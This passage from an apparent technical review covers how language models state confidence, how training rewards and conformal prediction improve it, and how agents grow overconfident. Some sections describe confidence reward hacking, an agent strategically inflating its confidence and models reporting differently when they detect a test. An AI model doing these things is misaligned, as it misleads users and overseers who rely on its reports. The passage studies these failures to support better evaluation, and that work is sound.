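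The largest gap between stated confidence and results comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%. Over about three weeks it resolved nine (10.3%), with proofs or counterexamples that a proof checker accepted. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

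Some of this gap probably comes from how the list was made. A model that picks the conjectures with the highest estimates tends to pick ones it has overestimated, for the same reason that the maximum in Q-learning is biased upwards. The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to start. A solved conjecture had a higher forecast than an unsolved one 71% of the time, and the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the nine that were solved.

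Ordinary users rarely ask for a percentage, so how a chatbot expresses doubt in its prose also matters. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, includes expressing doubt among its five criteria. Staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated facts as current, and a handful changed materially over time. Repeated sampling on a single day would not expose an outdated fact if every sample contained it.

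### Where the percentage comes from

In small open models, stated confidence can omit much of the internal information about whether an answer is right. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B did so on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% of the 1,000 right. Its stated percentages scored 0.554 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The entropy of its first answer token scored 0.701, and a simple classifier Cacioli trained on its internal activations scored 0.805.

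In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) traced how a larger model arrives at its confidence rating. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, and the central pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. They asked whether the model assesses its answer only when a rating is requested, or does so while answering and stores the result. A language model processes text from left to right, and each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, so anything stored at the line break right after the answer must have been computed before the request.

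The researchers first added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the model's activations at one position and measured the effect on its stated rating. This worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon just before the rating. It had no effect at the position right after the line break. They then copied the line-break activations from a question the model had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions caused no such fall.

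Kumaran and colleagues then cut connections within the model. Preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control cut did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%. The rating therefore seems to come from a stored assessment rather than a re-evaluation of the answer. Most of these interventions had only partial effects, and the researchers think other pathways also contribute.

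The stored assessment also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures derived from token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the additional information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Stated confidence was still less accurate than the average token probability alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.75.

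A model's stated confidence may partly reflect its readiness to stand by its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and either submitted it to an imaginary user or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

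A difference of this kind can arise trivially. If a model withholds every answer below 70% confidence, its stated confidence predicts the decision perfectly even when it predicts correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. The argument is weaker for the four reasoning models, because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. This makes token probabilities a poor stand-in for the evidence in those models.

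*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. Newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave verdicts that were more consistent with their stated confidence than older models did. This is not necessarily progress, because the newer models could be committing more firmly to their verdicts without being better at identifying which are right.

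In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for directions in the activations that track accuracy and stated confidence, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open families. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one direction tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. Another direction tracked the confidence percentage the model stated. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

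Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information but fail to express it. The near-zero cosine supports this less than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. For example, height and weight are perpendicular axes on a chart, but taller people tend to be heavier.

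Their comparison of prompts is more useful to engineers. They recalculated the directions by contrasting questions with high and low values. The cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, but fell as low as −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. Many products ask for the answer and the confidence percentage together, as Sánchez did. It is unknown whether the sign also reverses in much larger models.

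### Ambiguous questions

If the question about Kazakhstan asks for the capital "in the 1990s" instead of in 1995, Almaty and Astana are both defensible answers, and a model that gives each half the time may have all the facts right. If it does the same when asked about 1995, it lacks a fact. Semantic entropy is one bit in both cases, and a stated confidence of 50% in "Almaty" would be reasonable in both, so neither number distinguishes an ambiguous question from missing knowledge. The same problem arose with the fair coin and the two-sided trick coin. The distinction matters because the assistant should ask which year the user means when the question is ambiguous, but look up the answer when it lacks the fact.

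Ambiguity also makes it unclear what "correct" means. The right confidence in "Almaty" is 100% if the grader accepts either city, but zero if the grader was thinking of 1999. The study of conjectures had the same problem. Two of the model's solutions exploited conditions missing from the written statements, so they were correct for the statements as written but did not answer what the original mathematicians had asked. The forecasts' score for ranking the 92 conjectures then open was 0.718 if both solutions counted as failures and 0.660 if both counted as successes.

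*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined doubt about what a partner's words refer to. GPT-4.1 had to place the right pieces in a puzzle it worked on with a partner. It gave its chosen pieces an average token probability of 0.973, but only 53% of its 554 placements were correct. These figures don't show how many errors came from unclear messages and how many from misreading the picture, and even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not show this.

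Full Fact found a similar failure in chatbots' answers to everyday questions. Some rules differ between the four UK nations, so a question about them that doesn't name a nation has several right answers. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking where the user lives would have been more useful than giving a low confidence percentage.

Engineers can better separate ambiguity in a question from gaps in the model's knowledge by writing out the question's possible readings and sampling answers to each. If the answers vary between readings but agree within each one, the question is ambiguous. If they still vary within a reading, the model probably lacks knowledge. In the "the 1990s" example, specifying 1995 or 1999 should remove the whole bit of entropy. The method works only if the list of readings is complete, and consistent answers within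 a reading can still be wrong.

### How people read a confidence label

Some safety arguments rely on users to check an answer when the chatbot signals doubt. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how 5,151 American adults respond to such signals. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator, some showed sources, and others signalled high or low confidence through a label, a coloured message, cautious wording or a percentage (85% or 30%).

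The signals had little effect on how accurate participants thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, participants rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, although the wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose five times too high. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, though trust fell more, on average, among those who had seen a high-confidence signal.

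In interviews, eight chatbot users interpreted confidence percentages in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as its faithfulness to a source. Several switched between meanings during the conversation. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Someone who reads 85% that way could be misled even if the figure is perfectly calibrated.

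Participants in the large experiment only rated a screenshot and had nothing at stake. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. When the system's certainty was high, their confidence in their own decisions was roughly a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale. The system's certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did. This effect is also small, but it shows that an unjustified percentage can make users surer of themselves. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless developers have validated it for the task and the deployment.

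### Claims for an untrained percentage

Without special training or later correction, verbalized confidence supports the ranking claim best. It ranked conjectures usefully, and in Kumaran's tests it scored between 0.51 and 0.77 at telling right answers from wrong ones. Since 0.51 is close to guessing, developers have to measure ranking on their own task. They should also check how many answers get the same rating. GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above when it had only the relevant documents, which leaves little room for a threshold to separate them. Asking the model to choose from several labelled categories can help. When asked for a number, Gemma 4 31B gave 100 to more than 98% of the questions on one benchmark, but its ratings varied when it had to choose a category.

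The text-labelling results for Claude suggest that a calibration claim can hold for one model version, reasoning setting, prompt and task. It should not extend to harder questions, because stated confidence tends to fall less than accuracy does.

That pattern is also evidence against the detection claim. When irrelevant documents filled the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence dropped by less than one point, too little to trigger a fallback. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to define which inputs are unlike anything in its training data, so a developer would have to specify which kinds of unfamiliar input matter and test each one.

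A single confidence percentage cannot support a claim to separate ambiguity from ignorance, because it has no separate parts for the two. It cannot support a coverage claim either, because coverage requires a set or an interval, and the percentage is attached to only one answer.

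## Training language models to report their confidence accurately

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but they first have to change what the training rewards.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, a model never maximizes its expected score by saying "I don't know", whatever probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They argue that adding one more test for made-up facts would not help much while the benchmarks that developers compete on still reward guessing.

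Models may guess even when the user asks them not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

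$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p>t$. For a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. By varying $t$, an evaluator can check whether a model abstains at the right times without ever asking it for a percentage.

### A reward for honest percentages

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward in training instead. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness:

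$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1.0. Right-or-wrong grading would give it an average of 0.70 in both cases. If the model honestly reports its chance of being right, $p$, it scores $p^2$ on average. This score grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

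That last property is easy to lose. Without the first term, an honest report at 70% earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. Replacing the squared gap with the logarithmic loss causes the same problem, even though that loss is also a proper scoring rule. An honest report at 50% then earns $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, which is still less than a deliberate error earns. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". They show that it can arise on some questions in practical datasets but not others, and give methods for constructing rewards that prevent it.

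Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs, so some questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. In a separate run, they trained on maths problems. The "New tasks" figures in the table are averages over six other datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

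| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, reward with confidence term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

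On the training task, the confidence term removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On new tasks, training on HotpotQA that scored only whether answers were right or wrong left the model worse calibrated than it was before training. Adding the confidence term roughly halved that error, but the remaining 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy is far too large for an alarm with a fixed threshold.

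The new reward accounts for most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained with the ordinary reward to write out its doubts before giving a percentage, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they stopped it from writing out its doubts.

A second group, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), got a similar result in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* with a reward that is algebraically the same. Training lowered the ECE on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

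### Accuracy nearby, consistency far away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer the best available explanation of why calibration holds up so much better on the training task than elsewhere. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, so it had to reflect whether they knew the answer, not whether they could check one they had already written.

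For each question the researchers computed two quantities from the model's probabilities for the options. Accuracy is the probability on the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, wherever they fall:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

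Yax and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and a readout that turns the model's final activations into a number between 0 and 1. This experiment is cleaner than training a chatbot to write percentages, but more artificial, because the retrained models can no longer answer questions. The researchers held out whole topics for testing, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. On these topics, the correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the percentages the models stated before training, and rose to 0.73 after training.

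Plots of the individual questions show that this result is less successful than it looks. On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on many questions where accuracy was close to zero, because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, though the model did worse than that on many questions. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

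The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. It consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set included easy additions and harder multiplications. To see whether this closeness explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every model on every dataset. The last column below shows confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models.

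| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy minus consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

The models' confidence tracked their accuracy in arithmetic but their consistency in science and medicine. On individual questions, too, confidence came closer to consistency rather than accuracy the further a question was from its nearest training questions, with a correlation of 0.49.

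Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to other subjects. Accuracy tracking appeared later and, in science and medicine, did not extend beyond the training questions. This suggests that the models learned how well they do on particular kinds of question.

A model answers from what it learned in training, without access to the truth. If its training text contained a common mistake, it may repeat that mistake as consistently as it gives correct answers. For example, a model might always name Astana as Kazakhstan's capital in 1995, when the capital was Almaty. If its reported confidence tracks consistency, that confidence will be high and won't flag the error.

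Such a confidence can still be calibrated on average. For example, a model might state 80% for every answer it always repeats, and 80% of those answers might be right. In a field where only 60% of such answers are right, stating 80% is twenty percentage points too high. This may partly explain the calibration errors that Damani and colleagues found on new tasks, though nobody has tested the connection.

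A readout at the end of the network might simply copy consistency from the output probabilities, so Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the readout halfway through. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. In science and medicine, confidence still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

The differences in correlation are moderate, and the models were small and answered without written reasoning. Consistent answers are often right, so the consistency signal is still useful in unfamiliar subjects. There is also some evidence that stated confidence can carry information that agreement between answers does not. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 100 trivia questions without any special training. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 for two models at telling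 right answers from wrong ones, while agreement with three further samples scored 0.765 and 0.790. The further samples unanimously agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The scores are rough because there were so few errors.

### Whether models act on their doubts

A model's stated confidence protects people only if low confidence leads to some action, the simplest being for the model to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives some evidence that models' stated confidence and their abstentions go together. Stated confidence helped predict when each of four models would abstain, even after the analysis accounted for a separate, calibrated confidence measure. However, the calibrated measure was better at identifying correct answers, and its correlation with stated confidence was only 0.3 to 0.4.

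Abstaining is only useful if it removes more wrong answers than right ones. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by letting a model abstain and then making it guess anyway. The forced guesses show how many errors the abstentions prevented and how many right answers they withheld. The method needs no training. The prompt includes a request for the model's confidence, principles such as truthfulness, and payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected payoff is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so a model that maximizes its expected payoff should answer only when $p$ is above 0.7.

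On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the time, and 53% of its answers were wrong. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced the error rate to 22%, but the model then withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the payoffs, it answered 56% of the questions. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and kept 81% of its right ones, but 35.5% of the answers it gave were still wrong. If its confidence had been accurate and it had followed the payoffs, at most 30% would have been wrong.

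For this model, software that rejected the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better, leaving the same number of answers with 32.3% of them wrong. But Zong and colleagues found the payoffs more effective on average across three models. A developer who needs a dependable threshold may still prefer to put it in external software, where an assessor can inspect it.

Training can also teach a model to signal doubt before it finishes an answer. Guo and colleagues trained one to insert a marker when its reasoning became unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. These rewards favour the marker when the chance of being right is below 57%. A small classifier then used the model's activations near the marker to decide whether to look up more information. This system flagged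 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training. However, wrong answers were easy to catch because the trained model got about 71% of its answers wrong across six datasets, and flagging every answer would have caught every error.

### Agents whose errors build up

An agent that searches files, edits them and sends messages can fail because of one bad step among fifty. Multiplying the confidence of each step can give the wrong probability of the whole task succeeding, even if every step is perfectly calibrated, because the steps may not be independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coin flip in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, so the product is 25%. If both succeed when the coin lands heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first needs heads and the second needs tails on the same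 flip, the task never succeeds.

Mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs. On one set of simulated household tasks, multiplying the measured success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the actual chance of completing all 20 without a mistake was 0.62.

Lin and colleagues therefore had agents state, at every step, their confidence in the current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared each forecast of success with the final outcome and reported results for early and late steps separately. They also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. They calculated error margins by resampling complete runs (or complete games for the household tasks), because all steps of a run share one outcome. The agents were ordinary models with no special training in reporting confidence.

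The experiments used 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each, and household tasks, with at most fifty steps each. The gaps below are the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
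| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were heavily overconfident late in a task, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. On the household tasks, successful runs usually end early, so a run still going at step 45 will probably fail. The agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this.

Calibration error averaged over all steps can hide overconfidence at late steps. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the overall error was 0.125, which combined underconfidence at early steps with overconfidence at late ones. Recalibrating on all steps together reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

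The agents' forecasts ranked runs no better on the household tasks. The step count alone scored 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama at telling successful runs from failures, while the agents' own forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing, so a monitor that relied on them would have worked better without them. Recalibration lowered Llama's calibration error to almost zero by giving nearly the same forecast everywhere, which made the forecasts useless for telling successes from failures. On HotpotQA the agents' forecasts beat the step count, clearly for Gemini and only slightly for Qwen, so a developer has to compare the two for each product.

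The household simulator also makes it possible to identify the first wrong step, which came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama. The agents later undid the damage in roughly six cases out of ten, but Qwen then completed the task in only 10% of the affected runs and Llama in 8%, because recovery had used up the steps they were allowed. A warning therefore has to come early, but both agents stated about 85% confidence in the first wrong action.

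### Could a trained report be a performance?

Stating "70%" is a learned behaviour, so the rewards that shape it can also distort it. The squared penalty only weakly discourages small exaggerations. Suppose an operator adds a bonus whenever an agent states at least 80%, because confident agents get more tasks. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 80% gives 0.48 plus the bonus. The agent therefore scores higher on average by exaggerating whenever the bonus is above 0.01.

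*The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a repeated game in which an agent reports its confidence and the user can only imperfectly check the results. The language-model agent severely inflated its confidence in nearly every state of the game. On real tasks, the strategic incentives also made its reports less informative, so even a user who expects exaggeration and corrects for it can recover only part of the information.

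Incentives can be verbal as well as numerical. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a study of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, notes that praising caution or confident brevity can change how many errors are hedged, even when the questions are equally difficult. If a model recognizes a calibration test and reports its confidence more carefully there, the test result will not reflect its behaviour in use.

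Some evidence suggests that trained confidence reports reflect information inside the model and are not produced only to satisfy the grader. Yax and colleagues could read the consistency signal from the middle of the network, before the model produced any output. Guo and colleagues found that training mainly sharpened a confidence pattern already present in the activations. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, better ranking carried over to tasks that had never been rewarded. But none of these experiments gave a model an incentive to exaggerate. They support the view that the model contains useful information, but it could still misreport that information when it has an incentive to do so.

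An assessor can test whether a model distorts its reported confidence by asking the same questions while varying only the stated incentives or the cues that it is being tested. If confidence changes but accuracy doesn't, the incentives or cues have affected the model's reporting rather than its ability. Logs from real use, scored against outcomes, allow the same comparison without relying on a disguised test that the model might detect.

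Other checks compare a model's responses with each other. If a question has one right answer, the model's confidences in different answers should add up to at most 100%. Damani and colleagues found sums close to 100% on HotpotQA but above it on unfamiliar datasets, even after calibration training. This check needs no answer key. *Position* argues more generally that many failures become visible only when one compares responses to related inputs. Another simple test is to reword the request for a confidence figure. When Meyer and colleagues did this while keeping the answers fixed, 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8 changed.

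A classifier that reads the model's activations doesn't use its written report of confidence, but it still depends on what the model has learned. If the model strongly encodes a false claim as true, its activations may look the same as they do for a true claim. Catching those errors requires outside evidence, such as a document search, a calculation or a person who knows the answer.

### What training adds to the five claims

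Training makes the calibration claim much stronger for the task the model was trained on. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 with hardly any loss of accuracy is good evidence for that task, provided the deployed product gives the model no incentive to exaggerate its confidence. For a new subject, the developer has to measure calibration again. For an agent, the claim has to hold at each stage of a task, and the developer has to report the late steps separately.

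The ranking of answers by confidence improves more broadly. In the HotpotQA experiment, the score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.50 with the ordinary reward to 0.69 on the same task and 0.68 on new tasks. The safety case's claim should exclude errors that the model makes consistently, unless tests on known misconceptions show that the model gives them lower confidence.

Training helps detection less, because on unfamiliar questions the trained confidence shifts towards reflecting how consistent the model's answers are. It can therefore fall when the answers vary, but not when the model is consistently wrong. A monitor can't tell from the confidence score alone that this shift has happened. Separately measuring how far a question is from the training questions could help, since this distance predicted the shift in Yax and colleagues' main experiment.

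A single percentage still cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Guo and colleagues call wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5 "epistemic" errors and the rest "aleatoric", and report that training reduced the epistemic share from 92.4% to 34.9%. These labels depend only on how confident the model was when it erred. A wrong answer at 30% confidence is labelled aleatoric even if it came from a missing fact that more data would supply.

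Coverage does not follow from training either, since rewarding accurate percentages gives no guarantee about future cases.

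## Conformal prediction as a guarantee around any model

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee about future cases, which training cannot. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers, sized so that the set contains the correct answer at a rate chosen in advance. Because it treats the model as a black box, it works with a single network, an ensemble or a chatbot.

### Counting scores in order

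The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set, which is a batch of $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training. For the sign reader, the steps are:

1. Choose a target error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%.
2. Give each calibration photograph a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct sign.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. With 999 photographs, this is the 900th smallest.
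4. For a new photograph, output every sign whose score is at most $\hat q$.

Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.83. The set then contains every sign that the network gives a probability of at least 0.17. If a photograph gets 0.55 for "construction", 0.30 for "slippery road" and very little for anything else, the set contains only those two signs.

The guarantee requires the 999 calibration photographs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 photographs is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. When all 1,000 photographs are sorted by score, the new one is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 places. Its set contains the correct sign exactly when it is among the first 900, which has a probability of 90%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free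 Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) formally proves that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$.

The proof does not assume that the model is good. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that coverage depends on the scores being exchangeable, not on the model being correct. A bad model produces larger sets. Suppose a network gives random probabilities to ten kinds of road sign. The correct sign's score then looks like any other sign's, so with 90% coverage each sign gets into the set 90% of the time, and the average set lists nine of the ten. The sets have the promised coverage but barely narrow down which sign the car is facing.

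### One calibration set, and rare errors

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new photographs, but a product has only one calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the average guarantee does not ensure that coverage for a particular calibration set is close to the target. For independent cases without ties, the actual coverage follows a known distribution, which *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) states as

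$$C\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

With $n=999$ and $k=900$, coverage has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/1001}\approx0.0095$, or about one percentage point. Roughly one in twenty calibration sets gives coverage below 88.4%.

An error rate of 10% is far too high for many hazards. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil0.999(n+1)\rceil$. With 998 calibration cases, that is position 999, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer. A usable threshold requires at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 it is the largest score. But the actual error rate is above 0.1% for about 37% of calibration sets of that size, and above 0.3% for 5% of them.

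The same arithmetic applies to direct testing. If a system fails on 0.1% of trials, the probability of 3,000 independent trials without a failure is $0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$. Engineers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. A single failure raises that bound to 0.16%. Both bounds require independent trials, and 3,000 video frames from one drive are not independent.

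### Average coverage and coverage for each input

Coverage is also an average over inputs, so high coverage by day can hide low coverage at night. A passenger at night would prefer a guarantee for her own situation, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can give useful coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

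A calibration set almost never contains the exact input for which a prediction is needed, so the calibration data would look the same whatever the outcomes at that input were. A method that has to be right for every distribution must therefore allow for any outcome there. When the output is a number, such as a distance, the method's intervals would have to be infinitely long.

Engineers can still calibrate separately for a few named groups. With 999 daytime and 999 night-time photographs, the argument about order holds within each group, so each gets its own 90% guarantee. This method needs enough labelled cases for every group and, like multicalibration, provides no separate guarantee for groups that aren't listed.

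### A robot that asks when it has more than one option

A kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may find both a plastic bowl and a metal one, and a wrong guess could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a planner for such cases. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo then uses a conformal threshold to select which options to keep. If one remains, the robot carries it out; if several remain, it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right action isn't among them. Provided people answer correctly, the plan fails only when the set lacks the right action, so a guarantee on the set's coverage is also a guarantee on the plan's success.

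Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios and wanted the promised coverage to hold for that particular calibration set. They therefore used a stricter internal target, chosen so that coverage reaches the promised level with 99% confidence. By the Beta formula, promising 85% coverage from 400 scenarios requires a target of about 89%.

Tasks with several steps need another change, because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo treats a whole task as one case and gives it the score of its worst step. A threshold that includes the right action at the worst step also includes it at every other step, so the method avoids multiplying confidences step by step.

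The table shows results on real robots. "Simple Set" adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, which the researchers tuned to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Task and method | Promised | Plan correct | Task completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | none | 76% | 72% | 100% |
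| Sorting food, never asks | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | none | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, although the 76% for food sorting comes from 50 trials and has a 95% interval of about 62% to 87%. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, nine points below the 85% guaranteed for its plans. The guarantee covers the choice of action. It assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object and that the arm can do what the planner chose. A safety case would be wrong to quote the 85% as a rate of completed tasks.

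Switching the language model to GPT-3.5 had the effect the theory predicts. GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain option letters, but in tests of planning alone it still got 87% of kitchen plans right by asking for help in 86% of cases.

### Fewer questions and wider guarantees

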